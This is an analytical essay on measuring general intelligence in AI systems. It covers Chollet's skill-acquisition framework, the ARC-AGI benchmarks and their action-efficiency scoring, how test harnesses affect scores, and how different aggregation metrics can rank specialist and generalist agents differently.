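Chollet addresses the problems of scope and priors by using people as the standard. Human intelligence is itself specialised. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Chollet concluded that no absolute scale of intelligence makes sense, and that tasks relevant to people are the only scope that researchers can currently assess. The anYnt project's results, in which people did no better than Q-learning, fit this view.

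To make the starting point equal, Chollet proposed that tests should rely only on core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology for what people know at birth or acquire soon afterwards. It has four parts:

- objects hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- some things are agents that pursue goals
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides

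A test that needs nothing else gives no advantage to people who have read more or to machines with bigger databases. This is a reasonable defence of a human scope, but the list is not settled. Gurevich cites psychologists who think there may be a fifth part, about social partners, and Chollet acknowledges that nobody knows the exact set.

### What ARC held constant

ARC-AGI-1 was Chollet's practical substitute for the formula. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids (3.3 on average), and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle. The test-taker then gets a new first grid and must build the second, working out its size and getting every cell correct. The original rules allowed three tries, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

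ARC has 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 for private evaluation. Chollet wrote that every task had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder tasks. People in a later study could solve all of them without training.

| Part of the formula | How ARC handles it |
|---|---|
| Scope | Grid puzzles based on core knowledge |
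| Task value | The same for every task |
| Skill threshold | Every cell correct |
| Experience on the task | A few fixed examples |
| Experience before the test | Not limited by the puzzles themselves |
| Priors | Assumed to be core knowledge, but not measured |
| Generalisation difficulty | New, hand-made tasks, but no figure for each task |

The formula measures how much experience a system needs to reach a fixed level of skill, whereas ARC measures the skill it reaches with a fixed amount of experience on each task. This substitution is sensible if all test-takers start with similar knowledge. Otherwise, one may score higher only because it has seen more puzzles of this kind. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, which would rule out every large language model.

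ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task, which it describes as a key measure of efficiency. Entries in its annual competition are also limited to $50 of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. But Chollet's paper distinguishes efficient use of computing from efficient use of information. A model can be cheap to run on a puzzle even if training it on millions of similar ones was very expensive.

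### One kind of puzzle

A system could also be good at grid puzzles and not much else. Chollet's case for ARC was that people who do well on similar intelligence tests tend to do well at other mental tasks, but that correlation may not hold among machines. People who play chess well also tend to do well at other mental tasks, which is why researchers in the 1970s expected too much from a chess program.

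Chollet saw the parallel and called the claims for ARC highly speculative. He also acknowledged in the paper that nobody had tested whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test, and that many of the 1,000 tasks might share the same few ideas, which would let developers find shortcuts.

Developers did optimize directly for the test. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the start-up Poetiq adjusted the prompt for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the code around it, and reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, about 15 percentage points above the previous best. Such work can produce methods that are useful elsewhere, but the score alone doesn't show whether it has.

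### Scores in late 2026

The top scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are now close to the maximum. In June 2025, Claude Opus 4 had the best ARC-AGI-2 score in an ARC Prize comparison of reasoning models, at 8.6%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026.

Scores in the competition also rose. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in the 4 December results. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The organisers plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

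These scores are strong evidence that AI systems can now work out unfamiliar grid rules from a few examples. Comparing systems with very different starting points suggests that the scores are much weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense. The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so only large gaps between them are informative.

| System | Starting point | ARC-AGI-2 score |
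|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Pretrained on a vast amount of text | 90.4% |
| A model with 76 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 35.69% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern-matchers, no neural network | 13.33% |
| Vakde's transformer | Trained from scratch on ARC puzzles | 7% |

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program they built to see how far it could get with core knowledge and a search for short rules. AlexNot costs $0.000035 per task. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned everything from the ARC puzzles themselves, with the test answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Vakde argues that, excluding language models and systems that rely on large amounts of artificial data or on human knowledge built into their design, ARC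 is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data.

Under Chollet's formula, a system that solves a third of the tasks with almost no priors or experience could be more intelligent than one that solves nine tenths after training on much of the internet. ARC scores can't settle which is more intelligent, because they measure how many tasks a system solves, not the priors and experience it needed to solve them.

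Chollet suggested a more direct test in 2019. The test-taker would request new examples of a task, try each one and get feedback until it could reliably give the right answer. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor, comes closer to this test by counting the actions a player takes to finish a level, but it still can't measure what the player knew beforehand.

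## ARC-AGI-3: scoring by the number of actions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small puzzle games with no instructions, so the player must find out both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took on their first attempt. Every action an agent uses to explore counts against it, whereas in AdA's tests only the last trial counted.

### The games

Each game uses a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. People see the grid as a picture, while language models receive it as text. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action.

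The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers relied on core knowledge and avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to avoid games that were nearly copies of each other, which distort plain averages. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

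The ARC Prize Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the last 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder for both people and AI, and most of their mechanics don't appear in the public ones.

### From actions to a score

The metric is called relative human action efficiency (RHAE). An action is any input that affects the state of the game, so thinking and using other software are free. The human baseline for a level is the upper median among the people who completed it. If four or five people completed the level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the third most efficient. The score for a level the agent completes is then

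level score = min(1.15, (human baseline / agent's actions)²)

An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores (10/20)² = 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the Foundation considered too generous for such inefficient play. An agent that takes 100 actions would score 1%, but to save money the testers stop an agent once it has used five times the human median on a level. A completed level is therefore worth at least about 4%. (The equation in the Foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.)

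The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, and a level that the agent doesn't complete scores 0. Here is a made-up game with five levels.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (capped) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
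| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The total is 7.51, and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores about 50%. A second cap applies to the whole game. An agent that completes only the first four levels can't score more than (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them. The public games have between 6 and 10 levels, so an agent that fails only the last level can score at most 71% to 82%, depending on the number of levels.

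The final score is the plain average over all the games.

### What "solvable by humans" means

The Foundation recorded 486 members of the public making 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had at most 30 minutes for each game and could restart a level but not the whole game. Only first attempts counted. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that this was meant to measure learning efficiency rather than memorisation.

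A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people finished every level. The Foundation therefore describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, which is true but doesn't mean a typical person can solve them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the public games, including these.

| Game | Players | Players who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
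| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| g50t | 14 | 3 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

Across the 25 games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. In 15 of the games, fewer than half the players finished. The private games are harder, so their success rate is probably lower. The entry rule also lets some very hard games through by chance. If only one person in ten can solve a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two people in a group of ten will.

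A related problem is that people who fail a level don't affect its baseline. On the last level of sp80, the baseline comes from the only two players who completed the level. The pseudonymous critic momom2 objected to this in *momom2's Shortform* and argued that the metric guarantees high human scores, penalizes anything below them and hides superhuman play. In momom2's view, that makes the metric almost a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches the best humans.

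The last charge goes too far, since the baseline is now a median and models have scored at many points between 0 and 100%. But the objection does apply to the headline comparison at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, which was 100% for humans and less than 1% for AI. For humans, a game counted as solved if any two people finished it, while the AI score measured how efficiently a single model played. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A model therefore doesn't need 100% to match an ordinary person, though AI was still far behind in March.

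### A more forgiving baseline

At launch, the baseline for each level was the number of actions taken by the second-best player. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* noted that beating this baseline earned no bonus. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player's number of actions and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

The first change reduced the effect of luck. In at least one game, players had to make an early choice without enough information to know which option was shorter, and a wrong guess meant they could no longer finish in the fewest possible actions. With a very strict baseline, that one guess could largely determine the score. The higher cap addressed cases where players easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still scored below 100%.

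ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The AI figure is weak evidence about stronger agents, because the leading models were completing almost nothing at the time. If the second-best player needed 30 actions on a level and the median player needed 45, an agent that took 45 would have scored 44% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

The changes also made a perfect score slightly easier to get. ARC Prize describes 100% as matching or beating the baseline on every level, but an agent can now make up for a weak level by beating the baseline on others. In a game with six levels, an agent that gets the maximum score on each of the first five can take 26% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%.

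### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50% on the games reserved for testing commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

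GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI, since the model had done well at other games. OpenAI's researchers traced much of the problem to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees and remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

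OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised long records instead of cutting them off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

In his reply, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were available to every customer, even if they differed between companies, as long as testers reported the settings and the cost.

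When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, including the following results.

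| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games the AI could solve.

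With the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the harness can carry forward.

Later models have closed the small remaining gap. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% in November, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Other models remain near the bottom, which their ARC-AGI-2 scores would not have predicted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Different harnesses may account for part of the gap on ARC-AGI-3.

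### A model's score or a system's

Faisal reports standard-harness scores for three of the later models, which change the order at the top.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Constantin also warns against the widely quoted comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Astra had the adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

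However, the claim in the article's title is too strong. Preserving the reasoning lets a good model use what it has learned, but it doesn't make a model able to learn. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved in OpenAI's experiment, and it scored only 38.3% on games easier than the ones Astra played.

A score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on both the model and the harness. This is hard to avoid in a test of learning during play, because an agent can't learn from an experiment it has forgotten. The standard harness partly tests whether a model can write down everything it will need later. That skill is useful, but a model without it can still learn efficiently when its memory is intact. The adapter score seems the better measure of how well an agent adapts, provided that it uses the settings the company offers for all kinds of work.

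Some harnesses are built for particular games. Researchers at Duke University developed one using three public games, and the Foundation then tried it on others. On a version of tr87, it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, which shows that the model could read the grids and play through the text interface. On bp35, the score stayed at 0%, so the researchers' strategy did not work on every game.

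In the extreme case, the harness solves the games by itself. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. The Foundation doesn't accept scores on those games for its official leaderboard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* does accept them, and it includes a demonstration entry that scores 95.3% with as much human intelligence built in as possible.

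### What the count of actions leaves out

A main advantage of counting actions is that it penalises blind search. The winning entry in a 2025 preview competition was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen and tried them widely. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, far above what leading language models scored on the full benchmark in March 2026. The Foundation saw this as an informed search that relied on chance to find a winning combination. Such an agent can complete some levels, but the squared penalty keeps its score low.

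Thinking does not count as an action. In another harness, where Astra could write and run code, it built maze solvers and models of moving guards for a single game. An agent can use such a model to simulate thousands of moves and then play only the best ones. The human testers had no such tools. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of Astra and its software.

The human testers also had little reason to save actions, because they earned money for solving games within a time limit and pressing a key is often the quickest way to find out what it does. Astra's use of half as many actions is good evidence that it learned a lot from each one, but a person trying to save actions might also need fewer than the testers did.

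RHAE is based on the number of actions, so it also doesn't account for monetary cost. Astra's best run cost about $342 a game, while the testers' basic fee works out to $13 to $16 for each game they tried.

The score also does not penalize an agent for knowledge gained before the test, including from practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had trained on many tasks like those in the earlier ARC tests, whether or not their developers intended it. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. ARC-AGI-3's private games differ from the public ones to make such preparation harder.

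The average over games can also hide complete failures. An agent that plays half the games at the human baseline and fails every level of the rest scores 50%. An agent that completes every level with 41% more actions than the baseline gets the same score, although it is clearly broader. If leading models either understand a game and play it efficiently or don't understand it at all, as ARC Prize observed, their middling scores mostly reflect the levels they failed. A count of completed levels would then rank them similarly.

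An agent with a perfect score could still be narrow. All the games are deterministic, and each has a fixed goal that the player can reach in a short session. A program that could solve every small puzzle game of this kind would get 100%, even if it could not hold a conversation or cope with a rule that changes halfway through.

ARC Prize does not treat a full score as proof of general intelligence. It said so when it launched the benchmark and again after Astra's result, when it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It described the benchmark's scope as tightly bounded and acknowledged that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

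## The same three agents ranked by different metrics

An invented example with eight tasks shows how much the choice of metric can matter. On every task, a score of 1 means the agent does as well as the reference, such as a human player.

| Agent | Scores on tasks 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Specialist | 10, 10, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Generalist | 0.8 on every task |
| Dabbler | 0.05 on every task |

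The specialist is superb at two tasks, good at three and useless at the other three. The generalist falls a little short of the reference on every task. The dabbler earns some reward on every task but does none of them well. Most people who wanted a general agent would pick the generalist and probably rank the dabbler last.

| Measure | Specialist | Generalist | Dabbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.95 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
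| Median | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Capped mean | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Tasks above the reference | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Participation | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Nash average | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Simplicity weights, specialist's good tasks first | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Simplicity weights, specialist's failures first | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

### Averages and counts

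The specialist's mean comes mostly from its two scores of 10, which supply 20 of its 23.6 points. It would still have a mean of 2.5 if it failed the other six tasks. Changing the weights would not help much. If tasks 1 and 2 together had just over 8% of the weight, the specialist would beat the generalist however the tester divided the rest.

The median and the interquartile mean (IQM) ignore the size of those two scores, but they also ignore most of the failures. The median is 1.2 because the two middle scores are both 1.2. The IQM drops both 10s and two of the three zeros, then averages 0, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.2 to get 0.9. The specialist's lead on both measures depends on a single task. If one of its scores of 1.2 fell to 0, its median and IQM would both drop to 0.6, below the generalist's 0.8, while its mean would fall only to 2.8.

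The capped mean puts the agents in the expected order because it counts a score of 10 the same as a score of 1. The specialist gets full credit on five tasks and none on three, so it scores 5/8. It could still overtake the generalist on a badly chosen test, but the designer would have to add eight more copies of tasks the specialist does well on.

Counting tasks above the reference ranks the generalist and the dabbler equally, although the generalist scores 16 times higher. This result depends on the pass mark. At 0.75 instead of 1, the specialist would pass five tasks, the generalist eight and the dabbler none. Participation has the opposite problem, a pass mark so low that the dabbler ties with the generalist and beats the specialist. The geometric mean also puts the dabbler ahead of the specialist, because one zero is enough to make the specialist's score zero.

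The metric can also change how real agents rank. Agarwal and colleagues compared eight reinforcement learning agents on 55 Atari games and found that the median and the IQM ranked them differently. Two of the agents, DreamerV2 and M-IQN, scored more than 50 times human level on the game James Bond, which helped raise their means well above their medians.

### Percentiles

Under XLand's rule, the generalist beats the dabbler, scoring 0.8 against 0.05 at every percentile from the 0th to the 50th. The specialist's score is 0 up to the 28th percentile and then rises, passing 0.8 at about the 38th and reaching 1.2 before the median. The rule can't rank the specialist against the generalist because the specialist is behind at the low percentiles and ahead at the high ones. The same is true of the specialist and the dabbler.

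Stooke and colleagues designed the rule so that an agent expert at fewer than half the games ranks below a broader one. This specialist is good at five of the eight tasks, so it still ranks above the generalist. With one more failure, its median would be 0.6 and the generalist would rank above it. With two more failures, all its percentiles would be 0 and even the dabbler would rank above it.

The 10th percentile alone ranks the generalist first at 0.8, the dabbler second at 0.05 and the specialist last at 0. This ranking identifies the broadest agent but arguably puts the other two in the wrong order.

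### Nash averaging and voting

To calculate the Nash average, we first rescale each task's scores so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated it with a game in which each player chooses both agents and tasks. Lanctot and colleagues showed that a simpler game, in which one player chooses agents and an opponent chooses tasks, gives the same result. These are the rescaled scores and the weights the opponent chooses.

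| Tasks | Specialist | Generalist | Dabbler | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 52% |
| 3 to 5 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | 48% |

The specialist's Nash average is 0.52 because it scores 1 on tasks that carry 52% of the weight. The generalist scores 0.08 on those tasks and 1 on the other 48%, so its average is 0.52 × 0.08 + 0.48 × 1, also about 0.52. They tie because each is best on some tasks, as in the earlier example with the maze and the puzzle. Tasks 3 to 5 get no weight because the specialist does equally well on all five tasks, and the generalist does better on these three than on the first two.

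The tie is very weak evidence about breadth, because both agents would still score 0.52 if the specialist failed every task except task 1. Rescaling also makes the generalist appear to do very poorly on the first two tasks, where it is close to the reference.

Two voting methods rank different agents first. If each task counts as a vote, the specialist wins every pairwise contest, because it beats each of the other agents on five tasks and loses on three. The mean win rate, which is the average share of rivals an agent beats on each task, puts the generalist first with 0.69, ahead of the specialist with 0.63 and the dabbler with 0.19. The generalist never comes last, while the specialist does on three tasks. But without the dabbler, the specialist would rank first, with a win rate of 0.63 to the generalist's 0.38.

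Ranking first by mean win rate does seem harder for a narrow agent when there are many rivals. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. It assumes that training would give the model a perfect score on those tasks and change nothing else. The table shows the median result across all the models on two language-model benchmarks.

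| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Scores on these benchmarks can't exceed 1, so no model could win with a few enormous scores, as the specialist does. The mean was still the easiest rule to exploit on MMLU, because a developer can train on the subjects with the most room for improvement. On BIG-Bench Hard, it was about as hard to exploit as the median. Real training might raise scores less than Gordienko and colleagues assumed, or lower them on other tasks, so the counts would probably be higher for an actual developer.

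### Weights that favour simple tasks

To imitate the simplicity weights of Legg and Hutter, suppose the simplest task has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on down to 1/256, with scores capped at 1. If the specialist's five good tasks are the simplest, its score is

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 0.97

The generalist scores 0.80 however the tasks are ordered, because it has the same score on every task. If the specialist's three failures are the simplest tasks instead, it loses the first 7/8 of the weight and scores only 0.12.

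The specialist leads in 18 of the 56 ways to place the three failures among the eight positions, and it never leads if it fails either of the two simplest tasks. The choice of which tasks count as simple can therefore determine which agent ranks first.

This is only an imitation of universal intelligence, but the real measure has the same weakness. This is because the choice of reference machine can put almost all the weight on one environment, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also points out.

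### Adding a difficulty for each task

The order of the tasks also matters if it represents difficulty. If we assume each task covers one unit of difficulty and treat the capped scores as success rates, the formulas of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give these results, where a smaller spread means higher generality.

| Agent | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist, failing the three hardest tasks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
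| Specialist, failing the three easiest tasks | 5 | 5.5 | −1 |
| Generalist | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Dabbler | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0 |

The specialist has the same capped mean in both cases, which is why Dhar and colleagues consider a mean insufficient. If the specialist fails only the three hardest tasks, it counts as perfectly general. That is reasonable if the tasks differ only in difficulty, but misleading if those three are also the only ones that involve, say, language.

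The dabbler has a smaller spread than the generalist only because it succeeds so rarely. Normalised generality removes that advantage but leaves the two tied at 0, since neither does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Only capability shows that the generalist is much better.

### What eight scores leave out

The other metrics need data that the eight scores don't contain. The generalist's 0.8 could be its score on the first attempt or the thirteenth. The tests in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* would distinguish these cases by recording scores after different numbers of trials. To measure transfer and forgetting as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato do, a tester would need 72 scores per agent, eight from before training and another eight after training on each of the eight tasks.

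Chollet's measure would require figures for each agent's prior knowledge and experience, and action efficiency requires a count of actions on every level. The ARC Prize Foundation uses this count as a proxy for several things, including time, computing, risk and the number of situations an agent has to explore. ARC-AGI-3 caps the credit for beating the human baseline, so two runs can get the same score with different numbers of actions. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness for such games, therefore also reports total actions. The total can distinguish two efficient runs, but it doesn't show whether either agent is broad.

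For each of the ten cases, the last table lists a narrow agent that could score well and a second number that would reveal its narrowness. For the Atari scores, the main number is assumed to be the mean.

| Case | What it rewards | Narrow agent that scores well | Second number that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-normalised Atari scores | High scores relative to a human player | One with enormous scores on a few games and zeros elsewhere | Capped mean |
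| XLand percentiles | Few failures, and fair results on the weaker half of the tasks | One that can play only the kinds of game XLand generates | Participation on tasks from another source |
| Nash averaging | Doing well on tasks that rivals find hard | One that is best at a single task and fails the rest | Capped mean with equal weights |
| Weighted average of chosen tasks | Success on the tasks the designer selected or repeated | One tuned to those tasks | Average score on the tasks left out |
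| AdA's 20th percentile after practice | Mastering most new tasks within a few trials | One that never scores on almost a fifth of the tasks | Participation on the last trial |
| Transfer and forgetting | Keeping old skills and using them to learn new ones | One trained on 20 near copies of the same task | Final average on a sequence of dissimilar tasks |
| Universal intelligence | Success in environments with short descriptions | One built for the environments that the reference machine makes simplest | Score with a different reference machine |
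| Generality by difficulty | Failing only above a certain difficulty | One that lacks a whole skill needed only for the hardest tasks | Capability on each skill separately |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Learning a lot from little knowledge and practice | One that learns one task in ten extremely cheaply | Share of tasks it can learn at all |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Finishing unfamiliar games in few actions | One that plays half the games efficiently and fails every level of the rest | Share of games in which it completes a level |
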